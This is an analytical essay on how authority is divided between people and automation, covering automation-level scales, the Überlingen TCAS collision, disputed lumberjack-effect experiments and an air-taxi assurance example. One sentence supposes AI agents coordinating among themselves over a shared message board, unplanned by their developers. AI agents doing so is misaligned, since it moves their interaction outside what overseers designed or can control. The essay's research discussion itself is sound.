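The right to change how the team works includes the right to change who takes part and which rules apply. Levels-of-automation scales leave out this second layer of authority.

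Four yes-or-no rights give 16 combinations, but the five levels use only four of them, since AL0 and AL1 both have "no" for all four rights. No level describes an air-taxi co-pilot that may start a task but not carry it out, such as one that may order the crew to abandon a landing but must leave the flying to the pilot. Designers could avoid this problem by recording the answer for each right instead of a level.

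An actor's level also isn't permanent. Hasan and colleagues write it as a function:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The collaboration pattern includes how the team is organised and how it makes decisions, for instance by voting or by human approval. An example is an existing tool in which several AI agents help a user write and rank software requirements. While one agent drafts the requirements, the developer and quality-assurance agents only make suggestions, so they are at AL1. When the team ranks the requirements, each of these agents produces its own ranking, which contributes directly to the result, so they move to AL2.

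This is one worked example in what Hasan and colleagues call a vision paper. They haven't yet specified the function f, so nobody can use it to calculate a level. They also match AL2 to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, so a system that needs consent and one that acts unless somebody objects could both be at AL2. A designer would have to specify the difference elsewhere in the model, such as in a rule that requires human approval before a task.

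In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 existing requirements for robots from 14 sources, including NASA, aviation and robotics standards. They sorted the requirements into 21 subcategories and marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led, shared, or some combination of these.

Their account of failures shows why dividing roles into smaller parts is useful. The robot detects the failure and may put itself into a safe mode, a human usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. Calling the human a "supervisor" would hide the fact that detection, choice and execution are allocated differently.

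"Shared" is less precise, because Mavridou and colleagues also match it to levels 5 and 6. The term doesn't specify what happens if the human stays silent. They warn that uncertainty about who is in charge of shared tasks contributes to safety incidents, and call for a clear division of responsibilities.

The taxonomy assumes that humans keep ultimate authority and that control runs mainly from human to robot. Some of the five experts who reviewed it questioned the second assumption. They described situations, especially under time pressure or after a mistake, in which a robot has to guide or temporarily overrule a person.

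Only 11 of the 361 requirements were about overriding or shutting down the robot, as were only 4 of 448 in a second collection from 19 other sources. The first collection had 11 requirements for recovering from failure, and the second had 1. Mavridou and colleagues interpret this as a real gap in specifications. The counts are weaker evidence of a gap for override than for recovery, because one well-written override requirement can cover a whole robot, whereas different failures often need different recoveries.

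### The rights behind the role names

The table below breaks each role and level down into five rights and duties. Vetoing means blocking an action that another team member has proposed or chosen, and taking over means doing the work in that member's place. "Unstated" means the definition leaves the matter open. Some of the other entries are interpretations.

| Role or level | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto | Who monitors | Who can take over |
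| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scholtz: supervisor | Human, for goals | Human, for goals | Human | Human | Unstated |
| Scholtz: operator | Unstated | Human, for the robot's behaviour | Human | Human | Human |
| Scholtz: mechanic | Unstated | Human, for repairs | Unstated | Human, after a repair | Unstated |
| Scholtz: teammate | Unstated | Human, within the supervisor's goals | Human | Unstated | Unstated |
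| Scholtz: bystander | Unstated | Not the bystander | Not the bystander | Unstated | Not the bystander |
| OECD: in the loop | Machine | Human | Human | Unstated | Unstated |
| OECD: on the loop | Machine | Machine | Human | Human | Unstated |
| OECD: out of the loop | Machine | Machine | No human | No human | No human |
| Feng and colleagues: operator | Either | User | User | Both | User already leads |
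| Feng and colleagues: collaborator | Either | Both | User | Both | User, at any time |
| Feng and colleagues: consultant | Agent | Agent, after asking advice | User, by pausing it | User | Perhaps no one |
| Feng and colleagues: approver | Agent | User for some actions, agent for the rest | User, for those actions | User, optionally | Unstated |
| Feng and colleagues: observer | Agent | Agent | User, by shutting it down | User, through logs | No one |
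| AL0 | Human | Human | Human | Unstated | Human already leads |
| AL1 | AI | Human | Human | Unstated | Human already leads |
| AL2 | Human, by assigning the task | Depends on context | Depends on context | Unstated | Unstated |
| AL3 | Either | AI, except for critical decisions | Human, for critical decisions | Unstated | Unstated |
| AL4 | AI | AI | Unstated | Human | Unstated |
| Human-led function | Either | Human | Human | Unstated | Human already leads |
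| Shared function | Robot | Human or robot | Human | Unstated | Unstated |
| Robot-led function | Robot | Robot | Human, if there is an override | Unstated | Human, if there is an override |

Ten of the 21 rows leave open who can take over. This matters most for machines that can't simply stop. A pilot who vetoes the co-pilot's approach rules out one way of landing, but someone still has to fly the aircraft.

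Every veto holder the table names is a human or a "user". None of the roles explicitly gives a machine the right to block a person's action, although the 1951 report on air traffic control proposed equipment that would do so. A designer who wanted the air taxi's co-pilot to refuse a landing site beyond the battery's range would have to add that right separately.

The table has no column for responsibility because none of these definitions assigns it consistently. Mavridou and colleagues have a subcategory called "responsibility delineation", but its example requirement concerns indicating whether the human or the system should perform an operation at a given time. In the terms used here, that is function allocation. Such an indication would let a pilot know whether to fly the aircraft, but not who is responsible for a bad landing.

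## Arrangements that levels and roles cannot describe

Levels and roles both give a short name to an arrangement of authority. This works well when people use only a few arrangements, or when the arrangements fall into a few kinds that behave alike. But even the air taxi, with three team members and three functions, has many possible arrangements.

### Counting the air taxi's arrangements

The pilot, the automated co-pilot and the ground operator could each have authority to choose the landing site, fly the approach or switch off a faulty sensor. If exactly one of them has authority over each function, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible allocations.

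Authority can also be shared. Any one of the three members, any of the three pairs, or the whole team could then hold a function. That gives seven options for each function, and 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 allocations.

Scales such as Endsley and Kaber's, which assign each function to "human", "computer" or "both", sort these 343 allocations into only 27 patterns. "Human" could mean the pilot, the ground operator or the two together. "Both" could mean the co-pilot with the pilot, with the ground operator, or with both. If a designer writes "both" for all three functions, 27 allocations fit the description.

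Even 343 is too low, because it leaves out how a group uses its authority. Any member might be able to act alone, or all of them might have to agree. If each of the four groups with more than one member can use either rule, every function has 3 + (4 × 2) = 11 options, and the three functions together have 11³ = 1,331.

The large number of possible allocations doesn't prove much by itself, since nobody would build most of these systems. For example, the radio delay might rule out any role for the ground operator in flying the approach, which leaves three possible groups for that function and cuts the 343 allocations to 7 × 3 × 7 = 147. Some arrangements already in use don't fit the existing names either, so the problem remains even if designers only need names for the handful of arrangements that people use, as a defender of levels could fairly argue.

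### Autoflight features that don't form a ladder

In an airliner's autoflight system, the autopilot moves the flight controls, the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust, the flight director displays guidance that a pilot can follow by hand, and the flight management system calculates the route. Airlines write policies on how their crews should use these parts.

A 2013 working group report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, included a review of these policies. Some airlines let pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. Several airlines had started with explicit levels in a rigid hierarchy. After training and flying with them for some time, several concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist, because crews select the features independently and in different combinations. These airlines changed their policies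 to let pilots choose a suitable combination without reference to levels.

Combinations of features have no single order. Four features that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, though a real aircraft may block some of them. A ladder on which each rung adds one feature has only five rungs, so it leaves out 11 combinations. With the autopilot on and the autothrottle off, the machine moves the flight controls and the pilot sets the thrust. Reversing the settings swaps these tasks, so neither arrangement is a higher level than the other.

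This matters most when a crew is confused about what the automation is doing. Some policies recommend turning all of it off and flying manually until the crew has sorted out the problem. The working group warned that this may be too simple, because in some aircraft and situations it might be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave the automatic thrust on. An instruction to "go down a level" doesn't specify which feature to keep.

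One solution is to give each feature its own scale. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss this option in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, who defends levels while recognising many of their faults. They accept that researchers could use a separate hierarchy for each stage or system function, but object that researchers would end up describing one unique situation after another and lose the general predictions that were supposed to help designers. Losing those predictions is a serious problem for a theory of how people perform, but a much smaller one for an assurance case, which needs an exact description of one particular system.

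### Emergency interventions outside the scale

SAE International's driving levels cover only systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and some driver assistance, such as lane keeping assistance, because these systems intervene only momentarily and don't change the driver's role. In the edition dated 20 September 2026, which replaced the 2021 text, SAE International reworded the short descriptions of the levels but kept the exclusion.

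During emergency braking, the machine briefly takes authority over the brakes, though the driver's role may stay the same. It decides that the car should slow down, possibly because the driver has failed to brake. Two cars can both be at Level 0 even if only one has a machine with this authority. From Level 3 up, however, where the system does all the driving, SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of the system's job.

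Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the exclusion may be a useful simplification, but they question how well such an abstraction can serve as a framework for design specifications and regulation.

SAE International reasonably answers that other documents cover the excluded systems. In an interview published by SAE (2021), one of the people who revised the levels called the document a high-level "Constitution". The committee leaves other task forces to write consistent definitions for more specific areas. SAE's *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2021) provides these definitions for warnings and momentary interventions, which it places at Level 0. SAE International also states that the driving levels are not a safety standard, so anyone who treats them as a complete list of safety functions is misusing them.

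The active safety document resolves the complaint that the systems have no name, but it does not establish who has authority over the brakes. Its definitions describe what each system does and are not technical specifications, so a designer still has to decide, for instance, whether the car keeps braking if the driver presses the accelerator.

The length of an intervention is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the air taxi's co-pilot is allowed to pull the aircraft up for two seconds to avoid a drone, while the pilot flies the rest of the approach. Those two seconds could determine whether everyone survives, so the statement of authority has to include the co-pilot's authority to intervene.

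### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the crew of a possible conflict. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. Before the collision, the two units issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

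The times below are from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is the German air accident investigation bureau.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies | Finishes the instruction |
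| 21:35:03 | Crew keeps descending | Crew keeps descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Doesn't notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet | |

When the first advisory sounded in the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that it called for a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The copilot objected again after the second advisory, eight seconds before the collision.

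Unclear authority was not the only cause. The controller was working alone at two workstations, with part of his warning equipment switched off for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict too late. But the BFU also named the rules on TCAS as a systemic cause, describing them as incomplete and partly contradictory:

- The Tupolev operator's manual treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and called the response to a climb advisory a "recommendation". The same manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS.
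- The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories unless they invoked emergency authority.
- Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict.
- An FAA circular, which the BFU considered clear, was the basis for the Boeing operator's training.

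The controller and TCAS were therefore peers in practice. Neither commanded the other, and the two crews did not follow the same rule about which took priority. The controller and TCAS also had almost no means of coordinating, because TCAS didn't transmit its advisories to the ground automatically and the controller depended on the crews to report them by radio.

Assigning a level of automation wouldn't have resolved this. TCAS recommends one manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The human is free to refuse at that level, but the BFU concluded that TCAS can work only if pilots always follow its advisories, and that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. The scale also covers only one human and one computer, so it can't show whether the computer outranks a second human on the ground. Giving the controller a role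 name such as "supervisor" wouldn't have answered that question either.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier near-collision in almost identical circumstances, between two aircraft carrying 677 people over Japan in January 2001. Albright considers it unfair that many Americans blamed the Russian pilots. Albright says that under US rules, pilots were to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, whereas ICAO's rules did not cover such conflicts. The BFU did find several relevant ICAO texts, but they were unclear or inconsistent. It agrees that ICAO's operating procedures didn't deal with an advisory that coincided with a controller's instruction.

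The obvious remedy is to rank the two authorities, as the BFU proposed three months after the accident. It recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory until TCAS indicates that the conflict is over, even if a controller instructs otherwise. The requirement would not apply if complying were too dangerous. Ranking the authorities is a good remedy because two peers can't negotiate in the half-minute before a collision.

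The rule is much more detailed than a level or a role, though, because it specifies the two sources of instructions, which one prevails, when that precedence starts and ends, and an exception. It doesn't provide a way to tell the controller that he has temporarily lost authority over the aircraft's altitude, so the BFU separately recommended developing an automatic link to send advisories to the ground.

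Machines could also form a peer structure that nobody designed. For example, hundreds of AI agents meant to work separately might begin coordinating over a shared message board during a developer's test. No operator role would describe the authority they had over each other.

### Several people and several machines

The controller in Zurich was handling three aircraft on two radio frequencies. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he turned to an Airbus that was approaching another airport and whose crew had already called him twice. A message from the Airbus coincided with part of the Boeing's report of its TCAS descent. He had the same authority over the two aircraft at Überlingen as before, but the third aircraft took up the attention he needed to exercise it.

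In "m:N" operations, m operators handle N aircraft. Neogi and colleagues expect one person overseeing several large, fast automated aircraft to interact with them differently than a pilot or an airline dispatcher does, which would create different safety concerns. One NASA-funded project they describe, on small delivery drones, also considers teams of remote operators who hand drones over to each other.

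The number of arrangements grows quickly here too. If each aircraft has one operator, two operators can divide six aircraft between them in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the operators may also share an aircraft, there are three options for each aircraft and 3⁶ = 729 arrangements in total.

A company could avoid most of these by assigning each aircraft to exactly one operator at any time. It could then describe the operation as a set of one-to-one relationships, each with its own level, or give each operator Scholtz's supervisor role, which allows for several robots. This works as long as the aircraft need attention at different times.

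Suppose the air taxi's ground operator also oversees a second air taxi, and each co-pilot will change landing site unless she objects within ten seconds. She needs eight seconds to check a proposal, so if both co-pilots propose a change at the same time, she can check only one before the deadline. Each co-pilot is at level 6, and neither aircraft differs from the one-to-one case, but one of her two vetoes has become useless.

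The one-to-one description also leaves out the handover between operators. When an operator passes an aircraft to a colleague, each may briefly think the other has control, or both may send commands to the aircraft. The handover procedure has to state exactly when authority passes and what happens if the colleague doesn't accept it.

A crew that shares several machines raises further questions. Jamieson and Skraaning encountered some of them while helping to work out how people would operate highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents, each responsible for a component or subsystem, or with a single agent representing them all. Others were whether one crew member or everyone should communicate with the machines, and whether these exchanges should be private or open to the whole crew.

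They found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels. The answers affect authority as well as communication. Two operators could give conflicting instructions while each acting within their authority. If one privately tells an automated agent to close a valve, the other, not knowing this, may tell another agent to increase the flow through it.

### Machines that monitor people, and authority that moves

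In the roles described earlier, people watch machines, but some researchers are working on machines that watch people. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines physiological and behavioural data to estimate an operator's mental workload, so that a machine can detect when the person is in difficulty and adapt the help it gives. Rauffet considers placing the machine inside the team as a teammate or above it as a coach. The work on coaching includes an analysis of the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

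A machine coach that only gives advice has influence but no authority. If it may also take over when it judges that a person is struggling, it gains the right to change who does the work. The HAVEit engineers gave their automation this kind of right for emergencies. The earlier lists include no operator role in which a machine assesses whether a person is fit to continue, so they don't cover what should happen if the assessment is wrong. An air-taxi pilot who is concentrating hard on a difficult landing might produce the same readings as one who is overloaded. If the machine takes over and the pilot immediately takes control back, a designer has to decide whether the machine may try again.

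Authority can also move without any judgment about the person. Earlier studies found that aircraft like the air taxi can be hard to control as they change from flying on their wings to hovering, which led to proposals for an automated hover mode. Neogi and colleagues list several ways it could work, such as engaging by itself below a certain ground speed or automatically slowing the aircraft to a chosen hover point. They warn that some versions could reduce the pilot's awareness of the situation and ability to intervene. If the mode engages by itself, the pilot may lose authority over part of the approach by slowing down.

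Designers usually handle changing arrangements with adaptive automation. They can give each phase of a flight its own level of automation, and let the level change with the circumstances or the operator's state. The levels describe the arrangement before and after each change but not the transfer itself, including who may start it, whether the other side can refuse, and who controls the aircraft in between.

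If only one function changes hands at a time, there are 162 possible transfers (27 × 6) between the 27 air-taxi allocations with one holder for each function. Each allocation has six because any of the three functions could move to either of the two other members. A designer could forbid most of these transfers with a few rules, such as "the ground operator never flies the approach", but would have to write those rules separately from any level.

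### What finer scales can and can't recover

Several of these difficulties shrink if designers rate each function or stage separately. The airlines' autoflight combinations fit such a scheme easily. Emergency braking would fit too, as a function with its own high level. Rating each phase separately would also show some of the changes over time. This is a strong defence of scales, because separate ratings keep the familiar terms and add detail only where a system needs it.

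A simplification can also be useful without being complete. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends levels as "handy" and as the best thing researchers can currently offer designers, and argues that SAE International has shown their value by adopting them.

Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil and gas drilling, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, discussed Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's. A technical group had been reviewing the idea of levels over five or six meetings. When Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop found it useful, nobody said yes. He called levels an abstraction that wasn't "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. One unanswered question at a workshop, retold by two critics of levels, is weak evidence about engineers in general, but it suggests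 that a scale can help drivers and lawmakers talk about cars without helping engineers design drilling automation.

Finer scales still rate one machine against one unnamed human. A designer could replace "human" with "pilot" or "ground operator" and specify which of them prevails when they disagree. This would solve much of the problem, but the result would be a list of who holds authority over each function, with rules for conflicts and transfers. The level numbers would add little to that list.

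In the air taxi example, where two position sensors conflict, a designer using separate scales could put the sensor function at level 6, with five seconds to object. Shortly before touchdown, the co-pilot announces that it is about to switch off the suspect sensor. The pilot objects, but the ground operator, who can see the same readings, tells the co-pilot to go ahead. Level 6 gives "the human" a veto, but it doesn't specify whether the sensor stays on when one human objects and another overrules the objection.

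## Whether levels of automation predict how people perform

Safety arguments often depend on what a person will do when a machine makes a mistake. For the air taxi, designers might claim that if the co-pilot switches off the wrong sensor, the pilot will notice and take over in time. If people reliably recovered worse at higher levels of automation, the level would be evidence about that claim. Researchers have run experiments on this since the 1990s and still disagree about what a level predicts, especially for trained people doing complicated work.

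Most of the dispute concerns a trade-off that Christopher Wickens and his colleagues named the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes people perform worse when it fails. The suggested reason is that people lose situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what the system is doing and about to do. Some researchers treat the trade-off as settled. Johnson (2025), for example, cites it as a clear result of earlier work.

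### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They looked for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two amounts of automation, and combined the results of the 18 they found.

To rank such varied systems, they used a "degree of automation" that builds on Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. One system has a higher degree than another if it has a higher level within a stage, automates a later stage, or both. This measure can't rank a system with higher levels in the early stages against one with higher levels in the later stages, but none of the 18 experiments compared two such systems.

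Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by people's results, counting any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match, −1 if they are reversed, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives tau averaged across experiments.

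| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

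The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if there were no relation. All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the p-value for workload is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The results behind the averages vary a lot. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four, and rose in two, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's test of their own scale.

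The trade-off looked strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. Across these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This result is the most relevant to authority because it suggests that people handle breakdowns much worse once a machine starts choosing for them. Onnasch and colleagues recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover would be critical. But they found this pattern by searching the data afterwards, and the −0.90 comes from only the two experiments that measured performance after a breakdown.

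Tau also gives the direction of an effect but not its size. It could be the same whether takeover times rose from two seconds to three or from two to twenty. For an air taxi thirty seconds from touchdown, that difference would determine whether the pilot could recover.

### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of the four tested air force personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another tested military personnel on a futuristic task that overlapped with their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

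The results of these four experiments differ from the averages. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance but worsened that of the air force personnel, and tau was zero on every measure in the other two experiments. Only the controllers' experiment tested what happened after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that levels might predict how students perform laboratory tasks after a few hours of training, but that there was little evidence that they predict performance in complex work.

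Mica Endsley, who designed the scale with Kaber, later replied that some of these experiments were very small. The one with air force personnel had six participants, and the one with the futuristic task had three in each condition. A tau of zero means that researchers found no statistically significant difference, as we'd expect with so few people even if the effect were real. She is right, but experiments this small can't support the lumberjack effect either, so we can learn very little from them about professionals.

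### The nuclear simulator experiment

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning sought better evidence by using data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. The experiment used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room.

Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through test procedures for a plant's pressure relief system. Each crew did this in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. The scenarios had three phases:

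- In a test lasting about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves. One failed, which left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a separate block valve to compensate.
- A disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.
- The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty valve again.

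The failed valves and the disturbances differed across the four conditions. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, and automation accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in situation awareness scores. However, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty when the procedures were more automated.

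In their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an earlier procedure experiment in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, workload or situation awareness. This is weak evidence about professionals, because the presentation describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, and the reported statistics imply that there were only about six.

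### Whether the experiment was a proper test

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made five objections to the Halden experiment. One is enough to show that the experiment didn't refute the whole trade-off. As Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged, it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures. It could still show whether people handled a failure worse with more automation.

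Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve had failed, not the procedure system, which kept working and might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. I think this objection is only half right, and so does Endsley, who accepts the other four but considers the valve representative of many automation failures. The stuck valve left a condition in the procedure unmet, so the automation couldn't continue and the crew had to solve the problem. But nobody tested what happens when the procedure system gives a wrong instruction, which is closer to an air-taxi co-pilot switching off the wrong sensor.

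The objection to the awareness measure is strong. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared these ratings with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the 2014 meta-analysis also accepted indirect signs of awareness, such as errors. Their complaint about a double standard is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure any better, so the reported improvement in awareness remains doubtful.

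Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusions and added data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect in the larger dataset, but that figure depends on the assumed size of the effect. The extra data make a large effect less likely but do not rule out a small one.

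Finally, Wickens and colleagues wanted to give more weight to operators' own reports of difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that people may just dislike unfamiliar automation. Ratings can't replace measured performance, but if licensed operators said a system left them out of the loop, an assurance team would be unwise to dismiss this on the grounds that eight crews had coped.

The experiment therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but the effect's defenders have no comparable experiment confirming it for professional crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect applies to real work is an open question.

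Endsley also reviews 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents, and classes 58 per cent as involving people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that the problem affects trained pilots. It can't show that the risk rises with the level of automation, because a list of accidents omits the flights on which crews recovered.

Some of the inconsistency may come from what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis of driving studies, reports that drivers who do other tasks have worse situation awareness with either kind of automation than in manual driving. The car's level of automation doesn't specify whether the driver is doing other tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior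 and Engagement* that findings on partial automation are still mixed. In some studies drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving, while in others partial automation made it worse.

### Whether finer models would help

Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. In a 2018 article that opened a special issue on the subject, he proposed developing finer models and collecting data to test them, and was willing to add factors such as teamwork and trust. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argues that simpler or more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

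Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will produce better predictions. They quote a 1985 warning by Price that methods of allocating functions relied on large quantities of human performance data, matched to each new design, which didn't exist and probably never would. The amount of data needed supports their doubt, because researchers would have to cover many of the 10,000 possible profiles, with separate data for novices and experts and for different tasks.

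A finer model would also need a reliable way to determine a real system's level. In a 1998 Halden experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce these classifications from records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators replaced them with manual control. None of their formulas matched the experts' judgments, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. Airlines had a similar difficulty when they tried to rank combinations of autoflight features.

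Sheridan, who helped invent the ten levels, went further and said, according to EE World, that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and repeated trial and error. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to look up human performance in a table, but less of one for an assurance case, because trials of a particular design can be good evidence about that design even if nobody can generalise from them.

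### What counts as a failure

The argument over the stuck valve showed that researchers had not even agreed on a definition of automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy with three main categories. The air-taxi examples below are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | Air-taxi example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function, for instance through a fault in its hardware or programming | The co-pilot's computer shuts down |
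| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed, but on bad data or outside the conditions its designers planned for | The co-pilot follows a sensor that has drifted by ten metres |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design of the interaction misleads people or divides authority badly | The co-pilot enters a mode that removes the pilot's veto without showing it |

Skraaning and Jamieson put human and organisational mistakes, such as inadequate training, in a separate group. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, one of 15 commentaries, argues against this separation because a machine's design often causes the human mistake. In the Boeing 737 MAX case that Skraaning and Jamieson discuss, a sensor failed, and Boeing had not drawn attention to the new automation or how it would behave.

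Mumaw took the narrower view in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. The commentary *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* suggests a modest use for the taxonomy, which is to help people identify hazards when they test and evaluate working systems.

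Endsley objected that there was no evidence that people respond differently to the categories. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this in their rejoinder and said they were running simulator studies on systemic failures. They also noted that none of the 15 commentaries had defended the usual practice of testing people with a few stereotyped failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving research and found that 82 of 93 cases involved interaction breakdowns and only two involved systemic failures. We can therefore learn little from most of that research about how drivers respond when automation works correctly on bad data.

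An experiment that Cooke describes suggests that people's response to a failure can depend greatly on the kind of failure. Teams of three controlled a simulated drone that took reconnaissance photographs. When part of a display failed, people worked around it by telling each other the missing information. In other runs, an experimenter secretly played the third team member, an autonomous machine that misunderstood requests. The two real participants repeated their requests or gave up and moved on to the next target, and some assumed that the mistake was their own. A pilot who responded to the air taxi's co-pilot in this way might not use their veto.

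### What an assurance case can infer from a level

A system's level of automation is a good reason to look for hazards. At level 6, for example, an air-taxi pilot can only veto the automated co-pilot's actions within a limited time, and could lose track of why it is acting. The lumberjack effect is plausible enough to justify testing whether the pilot can still take over, although its size for trained pilots is unknown.

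The assurance team can't determine the result of that test from a level of automation. It shouldn't infer a recovery time from the level, or assume that a middle level is safe because it keeps the pilot "involved". Onnasch and colleagues rejected the rule that medium automation is best, because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without costs. The team also couldn't cite the Halden experiment to show that more automation is harmless, because results from eight nuclear crews dealing with a stuck valve are poor evidence of how a pilot would handle a misleading sensor.

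The team would need many trials with trained pilots, the real displays and the ground operator taking part, covering each kind of failure in the argument. If eight pilots each faced the failure once and all recovered, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a 69 per cent chance of success produces eight successes in a row about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing by the same method that pilots fail less than 1 per cent of the time would take 299 successes in a row. Repeating the test with the same few pilots wouldn't provide this evidence, since they would soon expect the fault.

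Cheaper participants can help with early design work. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects performance data on nuclear tasks from novices as well as from people with operating experience. But if the air taxi's designers can't afford enough trials with qualified pilots, they may do better to change who holds authority. For instance, they could forbid the co-pilot to switch off a position sensor during the last minute of an approach, and show that the aircraft can land safely or break off with both sensors on. The safety argument would then not depend on a pilot noticing and correcting a wrong disconnection within a few seconds.

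## Allocating authority and responsibility function by function

Designers can write a table with one row for each function instead of choosing a level or a role name. Each row records who may perform the function, who is responsible for its outcome and who can assist. The air taxi's pilot and ground operator then have separate entries, and two agents can share a function without a name for the arrangement.

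### Authorised agents and responsible agents

For any function f, let A(f) be the set of agents with authority to perform it, and R(f) the agent responsible for its outcome. If the pilot and the automated co-pilot may both fly the air taxi's approach but the pilot answers for it, the entries are:

- A(fly the approach) = {pilot, co-pilot}
- R(fly the approach) = pilot

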